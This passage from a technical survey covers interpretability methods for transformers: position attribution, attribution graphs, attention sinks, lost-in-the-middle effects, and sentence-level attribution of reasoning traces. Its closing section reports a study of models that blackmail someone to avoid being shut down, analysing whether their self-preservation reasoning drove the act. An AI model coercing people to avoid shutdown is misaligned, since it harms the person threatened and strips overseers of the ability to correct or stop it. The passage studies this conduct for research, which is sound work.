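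The effects at the 17 earlier positions are zero because the corrupted prompts change only the repeated prefix. The model still has to read the original "D", which is among those positions, to give the right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the zeros only as a check that their code works.

The experiment is better evidence about adding scores across positions. Cancellation between positive and negative scores removed only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score, though the loss may be much larger for individual edges.

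It also shows that circuits for rare and common tokens use their shared edges at nearly the same positions. The researchers compared how each shared edge distributed its score over the five positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 between circuits for tokens of similar frequency and 0.978 to 0.990 between circuits for tokens of different frequency. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. The researchers didn't rerun the model with edges restricted to particular positions, so the study can't show whether this difference affects the predictions.

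### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks are large components that do many unrelated things. An attribution graph divides the computation more finely, into features that people can often describe in words, such as "this is the name of an aunt". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the current form of these graphs. The method trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and position and can add to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that position in the same layer and all later ones. Training penalises feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token.

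When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is wrong, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens.

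The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the input to $t$ with respect to that activation. This has the same form as attribution patching with zero as the comparison. Because attention and normalisation stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another really is linear, and the edges into a feature sum exactly to its input. The approximation lies in the frozen model, which can respond differently from the real one when something in the prompt changes.

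Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only those that most influence the output. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. A more recent study, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), keeps enough features to explain 80% of the effect on the final logit and enough edges to explain 95% of what remains.

In principle, adding up all the paths from a token's embedding to the output gives that token a position score. The total can be incomplete because error terms have no incoming edges. If information from "Colosseum" passes through an error term at "city", the graph shows that influence starting at "city".

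Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for that word's first letter. "National" has very little influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't represent.

In the four-position example, a graph built with frozen attention would likewise reproduce the column of contributions from the first section, with zero for position 1, and would miss the effect of changing that position's key. An attribution graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why a head attended to the source position.

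### Explaining where a head attends

For some prompts, the main thing to explain is why the head attends where it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't show how the model found that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that without this kind of information, the graphs are useless for many prompts.

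They fill part of the gap by dividing up the attention score. Before softmax, a standard head's score for a source position $j$ is $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $x_t$ is the state at the attending position and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each state is a sum of features with activations $a$ and directions $v$, the score becomes

$$\sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a_n\; v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n,$$

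with $m$ ranging over the features at $t$ and $n$ over those at $j$. Further terms cover the bias and the part of each state that the features miss. Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features attracts or repels attention.

For "Aunt Sally", this showed heads at the second "Aunt" attending both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the first "Sally", but only from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. They had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to do this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in the self-repair described in the previous section.

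In another prompt, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The original graph again showed little more than attention to "B", the correct letter. The new method found heads that attend to features marking an answer as correct, and moving those features to a different option could make the model choose it. This explains the choice better, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

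The graph also has to show which heads carried each edge. Two features many layers apart can be connected by an enormous number of head sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and its attention part is a simple sum over heads. But edges then pass through the real MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, so the explanations may apply only to small changes around one particular prompt.

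Dividing up a score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. If a feature adds 3 to the score of every source position, the weights stay the same, yet the method assigns the feature a large contribution at each position. A head may also attend to "Sally" because another feature lowers the scores of other positions. The method calculates these negative contributions too, but a researcher has to find the important ones by inspection.

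Several other projects study how heads choose positions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among the features it finds. It also reports how much of each score remains unexplained, which is useful because a list of plausible features can otherwise look like a complete explanation.

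*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies attention itself, by training a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may have used different positions to reach the same answer.

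Frozen attention is still common in newer work. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future research. A token with no edges in such a graph may still have had an influence through the attention weights, which can be tested by replacing the token or patching its key.

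## Separating the effect of content from the effect of position

A token in the middle of a long prompt can get a low position score because its content is irrelevant to the answer, because the model makes poor use of anything in the middle of its input, or because the scoring method gives middle positions low scores regardless of how the model uses them. Attention flow is an extreme example of a biased method, since it is strongly biased toward early tokens.

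Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution scores favour particular words or positions. They explained two transformers on a pseudo-random classification task, where no word or position should consistently score higher than others. The model with more word bias in its explanations had less position bias. Bias in the scores can therefore depend on the model as well as the method.

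### Moving, swapping and scrambling

Moving the same content to several positions helps distinguish the explanations. Suppose the tenth of 20 documents gets a low score. An analyst can swap it with the last document, then record its new score and the effect of replacing its key token. Replacing the token is a useful reference because it tests the model directly and uses no formula that favours early or late positions.

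| Reason for the low score | Score at the end | Replacement effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content | Still low | Still near zero |
| Model underuses the middle | Rises | Rises |
| Method biased by position | Rises | About the same as in the middle |

More than one reason can apply, and the exchange also moves another document, so it's worth repeating with several partners.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, used a stricter test on small networks. Each input contained eight labelled items, followed by a query item whose label the network had to predict. Two positions held identical items, but only one had the correct label. The researchers then switched which position had the correct label. Because the items were identical, the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements measured the network's preference for one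 position over the other.

To test a whole set of scores by scrambling, the analyst averages the scores at each position over many texts to get a positional importance profile, then shuffles the words and computes the profile again. If the profile disappears, it came from the arrangement of the text, for instance because important words tend to open a paragraph. If it survives, it comes from the model or the method.

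### Positional importance in each layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, combined moving and scrambling. They scored positions with layer conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to internal states:

$$C_l(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_s^l} \cdot \frac{\partial x_s^l}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ scales all the embeddings from zero to their real values, and $m$ is the logit of the next token. The integral measures how much of the change in $m$ passes through the state at position $s$ after layer $l$. At the embeddings, this is ordinary Integrated Gradients. The scores of all positions sum to the same total at every layer, and Rahimi and colleagues rescaled this total to 1.

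They slid a ten-word window through each text, one word at a time, so every word they kept appeared once at each of the ten positions. They then averaged over words to get one profile per layer. They did this for GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3 8B on eight natural texts and a scrambled story.

The profiles for different texts, including the scrambled one, had an average correlation above 0.99. In the early layers, the last two of the ten words received 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if every position counted equally. This share rose with depth until nearly all of it fell on the last position. The first two words received over 25% in the earliest layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo and less in later layers, but they received little in any layer of Phi-2. With 50-word windows, the middle positions were even lower relative to both ends.

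Some of the shift in attribution toward recent positions in later layers would occur in any transformer, because conductance scores internal states, and after the last layer only the final position's state affects the prediction. A layer-20 profile concentrated at the end may therefore reflect information that came from much earlier in the text. The embedding profile better shows which input words influence the prediction most.

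The stability under scrambling is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rahimi and colleagues take it to show that the patterns are not specific to their method, but a method with a fixed preference for late positions would also give stable profiles. Profiles that share a tall peak can also correlate highly even when they differ elsewhere. Suppose two ten-word profiles both give 50% to the last word, 10% to the one before it, and 5% to each of the third through eighth words. If one gives the first two words 5% each and the other gives them 8% and 2%, the correlation is still 0.995.

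The study also found that, in most layers, function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance at recent positions than content words did, while content words had a larger share at the start. Averaging over all words at each position hides this difference.

### Why causal masking favours the first token

Wu and colleagues explain the preference for early positions with attention rollout, leaving out the residual connections. They prove that, as layers accumulate, the first token's share of the total approaches 1 for every later position, whatever the text. For any other source position $j$, the share after $t$ layers is at most

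$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants.

The random walk from the section on attention weights shows why. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices and the products of value matrices are bounded, so softmax gives every permitted position a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. In each layer, a walk at position $j$ therefore has a probability of at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of moving to an earlier position. It can never move to a later one, so it stays at position 1 once it gets there. A sliding attention window slows the walk, but it still ends at position 1.

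Many models also favour nearby tokens within each layer. ALiBi, a common scheme for this, subtracts $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. With ALiBi, the cumulative weight on a token $d$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+d}{d}\, e^{-md},$$

which peaks near $d = t/(e^m - 1)$. For 28 layers and $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 43 tokens back. More layers move it towards the start, and a stronger preference for nearby tokens moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding can have a similar but weaker effect.

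This formula produces an influence that peaks between the first and last positions rather than dipping there. It also omits residual connections. In the swap test, Wu and colleagues found that networks without residual connections or position encodings favoured the first position over the last by 8 percentage points with two layers and 11 with six. Adding residual connections raised the preference to 27 points with two layers and 14 with six, so it now decreased with depth.

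Training data also mattered. When the correct item was equally likely to be first or last during training, a network with a causal mask and rotary encoding did 47 points better on the first position and 24 points better on the last than it did on the middle. When the correct item was spread evenly over positions during training, this U-shape appeared only in deep networks with rotary encoding.

### How residual connections produce a U-shape

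Pretrained models don't give all their influence to the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by giving each layer its own balance between attention and the residual connection:

$$R^l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A^l.$$

Standard rollout sets every $\lambda_l$ to one half, but Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate each value from the model. In an earlier version of their paper, they divided the norm of the attention output by the sum of that norm and the norm of the state it was added to.

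This can produce a U-shape, for example, in a 28-layer model with a very long prompt, where every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. A walk that never jumps ends at the final position, a walk that jumps once can land anywhere, and a walk that jumps several times usually ends near the start. Few walks end in the middle, so positions there receive little attribution.

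The table gives the density of influence in each region, where 1 is an even share. The last column gives the gap, which *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) defines as the smaller of the two end densities minus the middle density. A positive gap means both ends have a higher density of influence than the middle.

| Attention share $\lambda$ | First tenth | Middle eight tenths | Last tenth | Gap |
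|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.01 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 1.63 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that causal masking tends to move influence towards the start of the prompt with each layer, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens tend to move it towards the end. The proofs assume that a later position never gives a larger share of its attention to any opening stretch of the prompt than an earlier position does. In the models they measured, violations of this assumption were rare and tiny.

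With infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the attention shares $\lambda_l$ add up to a finite total. If the total is infinite, as with any constant share above zero, all influence collapses onto the first token. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the finite-depth profiles matter more for position scores.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, these profiles were close to the measured influence of input tokens. The average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the version without residual connections.

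A more revealing test in the earlier version of the paper removed the content from the attention scores of models that use ALiBi, keeping only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured attention shares. For the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, the resulting profile had a rank correlation of 0.91 with measured influence, compared with −0.57 without the residual connections. A U-shape can therefore arise without any information about the words.

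However, the architecture alone doesn't determine the profile, because training determines the attention shares. For models with rotary encoding, the calculation also uses the trained attention weights and value projections. The BLOOM comparison measured influence with gradient norms averaged over 1,000 texts, so we can infer little from it about any single prompt.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) goes further and calls the neglected middle a "structural inevitability" of deep models of this kind. Its gradient measurements on Qwen2-0.5B show a U-shape that persists over the first 100 training steps, which is far too early to show what a fully trained model does. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that Hunyuan-A13B was worst at retrieving facts located 30% to 80% of the way through long inputs, and that this weakness shrank considerably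 with further training on long texts.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives far more attention than its content warrants. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

When no token is useful to an attention head, the head can direct its attention to a sink, a position whose short value vector adds almost nothing to the output. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. The causal mask also prevents the first token from attending to any other token, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, attention never adds information from the rest of the prompt to its state.

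*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks also prevent the states at different positions from mixing too much. In its experiments, a model trained with a special start token always at the beginning lost its sink when that token was missing at inference. Models trained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. Another theory holds that the model stores information at the sink and collects it later.

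To save memory, some systems keep the stored keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and that keeping just four initial tokens undoes the increase.

Masking the first token can therefore give it a very large leave-one-out score even if its meaning is irrelevant to the prediction. Replacing it with another ordinary word leaves a token in that position to act as the attention sink, so the score should come closer to measuring the effect of the word itself. A special start token is harder to score this way, because the model may have no sink without it.

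In some newer designs, a gate on the attention output lets a head add nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. Others use a learned sink that takes part in the softmax but corresponds to no token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested one and found that it absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while other heads still used the first token. With a learned sink, the attention weights on real tokens no longer sum to one.

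### How much recent models neglect the middle

"Lost in the middle" is the tendency of models to use information less well when it is in the middle of a long input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document at five positions from first to last and asked 500 questions per language. The table shows accuracy without extended reasoning at the best position minus that at the worst, in percentage points.

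| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The gaps for the larger models are small enough that chance may explain many of them. A 2-point gap is only ten questions. If accuracy were 70% everywhere and the results at the five positions were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of almost 5 points. Using the same questions at every position reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. The gap also doesn't show whether the worst position was in the middle.

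*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found much larger failures by placing the task itself among filler text. With about 8,000 tokens of context, a Qwen model solved 4% of tasks placed in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Putting a second copy of the task in the middle raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92% but left Qwen at 4%. With the second copy at the end instead, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the task was only at the end. The models could therefore solve the tasks, and their failures in the middle were probably due to position.

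The two studies differ in what they put in the middle of the prompt. Li and colleagues always ended the prompt with the question, so the model could use it to pick out relevant content when making its prediction. A task buried in filler may be much harder for a model to pick out. So when a recent large model answers a question about several documents, a low score for a middle document is more likely to reflect its content. If an instruction in the middle of a long prompt gets a low score, it is more plausible that the model failed to use it because of its position.

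Position can matter in short prompts too. When Qwen3-1.7B was given five worked examples, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 56.9 points depending on which option was correct. Without the examples, it varied by 15.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may introduce a bias, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the options. A positional preference can therefore come from the content of the prompt.

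### Splitting attention into position and content

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which makes it possible to split the attention of a first-layer head into two parts. For a fixed token at the attending position, the score before softmax is approximately the sum of a term for the source token and a term for its position. Softmax exponentiates this sum, turning it into a product:

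$$a_i = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}.$$

The factor $p_i$ depends only on the position, and $f_i$ depends only on the token at that position. Scaled to sum to one, the $p_i$ are the weights the head would assign if every token were the same.

In GPT-2 small, six of the 12 first-layer heads have a positional part that decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Together they produce something like an unordered list of recent words, which later parts of the model can use to recognise the language or subject of a text. Three other heads attend mainly to the previous five tokens and help recognise familiar sequences. Two attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token, so content largely determines their attention weights.

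The split is only approximate because normalisation rescales each embedding together with its position vector, by an amount that depends on both.

| Position | Positional part | Content factor | Attention weight | Weight minus positional part | Weight divided by positional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.57 |

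Position 1 has the largest weight only because of where it is. Positions 1 and 2 have equal content factors, but subtracting the positional part gives them different values. Dividing by the positional part gives them the same value and shows that the head weights the content at position 3 five times as heavily.

The same split works for ALiBi, which adds its distance penalty directly to the attention score, but rotary encoding has no separate term to remove. In later layers, the internal states mix content and position, so an analyst usually has to estimate the effect of position by averaging over many texts.

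### When to remove the average for a position

A position-matched control compares each score with the average at similar positions in other texts:

$$s_i' = s_i - \bar{s}_{b(i)},$$

where $b(i)$ is a group of positions, such as those between 40% and 42% of the way through.

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) used 50 such groups to compare how much attention the tokens of a document receive in 67 models. After they removed the positional averages, each model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. Without the second comparison, the agreement could have come from a profile common to all documents. The scores average attention from all later positions, so they describe how much a token is used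 in general rather than its influence on one prediction.

Word order explains only part of this agreement. In a related test on Pythia models, Maiorca and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 on ordinary text, 0.72 on text with shuffled words, and 0.60 on random tokens, though the texts also differed in length.

Subtracting each position's average score is appropriate for finding words that stand out for their position, or for correcting a method that adds a fixed amount at each position. It can hide a real effect when position is the reason for the model's behaviour. Suppose an instruction scores 0.02 in the middle of a prompt, where the average is 0.02, and 0.30 at the end, where the average is 0.20. The adjusted score in the middle is zero, which makes the instruction look irrelevant. The higher raw score at the end shows that the model can use the instruction but made little use of it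 in the middle.

The average also depends on which reference texts are used. If they all begin with instructions, the average for early positions includes the real influence of instructions, and subtracting it removes that influence from the prompt being studied. Moving the same passages through all positions, as Rahimi and colleagues did with words, avoids this. The reference texts should also resemble the prompt in length and format, since a token 200 positions from the end may be near the beginning of a short prompt but near the end of a long one.

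Subtraction also leaves some positional bias if position multiplies the effect of content. Suppose two words have effects of 1 and 3 at the end but 0.2 and 0.6 in the middle, because the model uses anything there one fifth as much. Subtracting each position's average gives −1 and 1 at the end but −0.2 and 0.2 in the middle, so the difference between the words still depends on position. Dividing by the average gives 0.5 and 1.5 in both places. But division works only for positive scores with averages well above zero, and like subtraction, it compares a token's score with the average at its position. To find out whether a token affected this particular output, the analyst needs the raw score from a method without its own positional bias.

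## Long contexts and reasoning the model wrote itself

Contracts, search results and a model's own reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Removing one token at a time then takes too long and reveals too little, so researchers usually score sentences or passages instead. When the text is the model's own reasoning, the model wrote each part in response to the parts before it, so an analyst who changes one sentence also has to decide whether to leave the later sentences unchanged.

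### Why single-token removal fails on long inputs

Leave-one-out scoring takes one forward pass per token, and each pass takes longer on a longer prompt. A prompt ten times as long therefore requires roughly 100 times as much computation or more.

Single tokens in a long prompt also tend to have tiny effects. If a summary draws on 2,000 words, removing one of them may barely change the summary's log-probability, and rounding can hide the change. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125.

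Repetition is a problem for leave-one-out attribution even with unlimited computing time. Long documents often state important facts several times, so many of their clues are redundant and get scores of zero. The same problem affects whole steps in reasoning text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that intervening on one reasoning step and leaving the rest in place had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps.

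### Sentences and passages as sources

Treating each sentence as one source takes fewer forward passes and leaves more natural text when a source is removed. It also solves the problem of redundant words within a sentence, but not of redundant sentences.

Scoring whole sentences or passages gives less detail than scoring individual tokens. If "Refunds take 30 days, not 14" gets a high score, the score doesn't show whether the model relied on the "30", the "14" or the "not". Opposing effects within a sentence can also cancel. Longer sentences and passages tend to get higher scores because they contain more tokens, so a ranking partly reflects length.

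One compromise is to score passages first and then the tokens inside the highest-scoring passage. For 10,000 tokens in 100 passages of 100 tokens, this takes about 200 removals instead of 10,000. But the first stage will miss a fact that appears in two passages.

*DeltaTrace* adds up its signed token shares to get totals for sentences or passages. Because the shares come from masking all the selected tokens at once, a sentence's total can differ from the effect of removing that sentence alone.

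### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimated the influence of every sentence from a small number of random removals. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, so that each has an even chance of staying, and delete the others.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability $p$ of the original response. Repeat with new subsets.
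3. Fit a linear model that predicts $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences were present, and use its weights as the scores.

If $v_{j,i}$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present in run $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ is the value of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ in that run, the fit chooses the weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \Bigl(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{j,i}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

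The second term, a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, the fit would have no unique solution when there are fewer runs than sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 runs, while leave-one-out scoring would take 98. Each ContextCite run leaves out about half the sentences, so every sentence is missing from about 16 runs, compared with one in leave-one-out scoring.

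The penalty suits responses that depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. In news summaries and answers to questions, few sentences were relevant by this measure, even when the context was long. A response that drew a little on every sentence would be harder to explain with 32 runs.

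Random removal also changes the scores of repeated facts. Suppose the metric is 1 if at least one copy of a fact remains and 0 otherwise. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so with $k$ copies and no penalty, each gets a weight of $1/2^{k-1}$. Two copies get one half each, as they would with Shapley values. Five copies get one sixteenth each, and the penalty may reduce these weights to zero. ContextCite therefore detects facts that appear twice much better than facts that appear in every paragraph.

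These scores show which sentences led to a statement, and those can differ from the sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sales figure, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while ContextCite should identify the sentence the model misread.

### AT2

ContextCite has to run its removals again for every new response. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the 2025 method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns from removals once and then scores new responses from their attention weights. The score of source $i$ is

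$$s_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, \bar a_{l,h}(i),$$

where $\bar a_{l,h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$, which stays the same for every prompt.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to sentence A and 0.1 to sentence B, and another gives 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B. Plain averaging scores both sentences at 0.35. If only the second head's attention predicted how much removing text from other prompts changed the model's output, AT2 might learn a coefficient of 0 for the first head and 1 for the second, and so score A at 0.1 and B at 0.6.

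Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples. For each example, they masked 32 random subsets of tokens, measured the probability of the response each time, and adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated well with the measured probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. Running 32 removals for every response would take as many passes after about 2,000 responses, so training saves compute only when explaining more responses than that.

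On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as linear models fitted separately to each response using many removals. It consistently did better than average attention and gradient norms. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task being tested. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. Scoring took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights.

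AT2's training rewards correlation, which ignores scale, so its scores are suitable for ranking sources but don't measure changes in log-probability. AT2 also uses only attention from the response's own tokens. If the model has stored the meaning of a clause at a comma, those tokens may attend to the comma rather than to the clause. The trained coefficients can't fully correct this because they weight heads and contain no information about where a position's content came from.

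Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before responding. The sources included the sentences of that reasoning, and AT2 again beat average attention and gradient norms. To measure the true effect of a reasoning sentence, they masked it and kept all the later reasoning as written, so the scores can't detect any influence the sentence had by changing what the model wrote later in its reasoning.

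### Keeping the later text or writing it again

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens, at £2 each. A model works out the total price in four steps:

1. 3 × 4 = 12 pens in boxes.
2. 12 + 5 = 17 pens in total.
3. 17 × 2 = 34 pounds.
4. The answer is 34.

Assume this model uses the latest result at each step and copies its answer from step 3. The table shows the model's answer after one step is changed.

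| Change | Answer with later steps kept | Answer with later steps rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 gives 13 | 34 | 36 |
| Step 2 gives 18 | 34 | 36 |
| Step 3 gives 35 | 35 | 35 |

If we keep the later steps, the error in step 1 has no influence on the answer, because step 2 still contains 17 and step 3 still contains 34. This means the model doesn't use step 1 directly when it answers. If we rewrite the later steps, the error carries through them to the answer, so the answer does depend on the content of step 1.

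Deleting a step can reverse the pattern. If we delete step 3 and make the model answer right after step 2, it may fail, but if we let it continue reasoning from step 2, it will probably write the multiplication again and reach 34.

Changing step 1 of the reasoning while keeping the later text fixed rules out only the influence that depends on the model writing different words. The change can still affect the answer through the internal states at later tokens. Keeping the later text can also create a contradiction, such as a 13 followed by a calculation that begins with 12.

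*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) estimates some of the missing influence without generating new text. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph in which generated tokens can influence later ones, then traces influence back through the graph to the prompt. In the pen problem, "3 boxes" could get credit for the answer through the 12, the 17 and the 34. The paper reports that this gives more faithful explanations than counting only the prompt's direct influence. But the graph describes a single text, so it can't show what the model would have written after a different step 1.

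### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) applies both approaches to the same reasoning traces. The researchers chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

In the resampling test, the model continued each trace 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it. The researchers compared the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Continuations from before the sentence often begin by restating it, which would make any sentence look unimportant, so the researchers kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They judged this with an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors that can be compared.

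Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations, and if they average half the length of the original trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. This fits the idea that plans direct the reasoning and calculations carry it out. The filter may also contribute to the difference. Embedding models often treat sentences that differ in a single number as nearly identical, so "12 pens" and "13 pens" might count as the same step. The filter could then remove a calculation error from the comparison even if the error changed the answer.

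In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first headed towards 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the proportion of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, failed to detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had a good plan by then but hadn't carried it out.

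The attention-suppression test keeps the text the same and applies attention knockout to one whole sentence at a time, in every layer and head, then measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This takes only one pass per sentence. In the binary-digits trace, the test linked the doubt about 20 in sentence 12 to the discrepancy pointed out in sentence 43 and the explanation given in sentence 66.

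The two tests agreed only weakly, so a sentence pair's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. The average rank correlation between the scores was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues still consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also counts influence through intermediate sentences.

In a third method, Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. They warn that these scores also depend on the sentence's position in the trace.

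### Ideas that come back after removal

When a sentence is removed from its reasoning, a model may express the same idea a few sentences later. In their follow-up study, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing. They then measured the sentence's importance using only the continuations in which the idea was absent.

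Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning an action had a larger effect. They conclude that the statements about self-preservation probably didn't drive the blackmail.

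Removing every sentence about survival from the trace doesn't remove any concern for survival that may exist in the model's internal states. The high score for plans may also be partly a result of the method, since a trace that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail.

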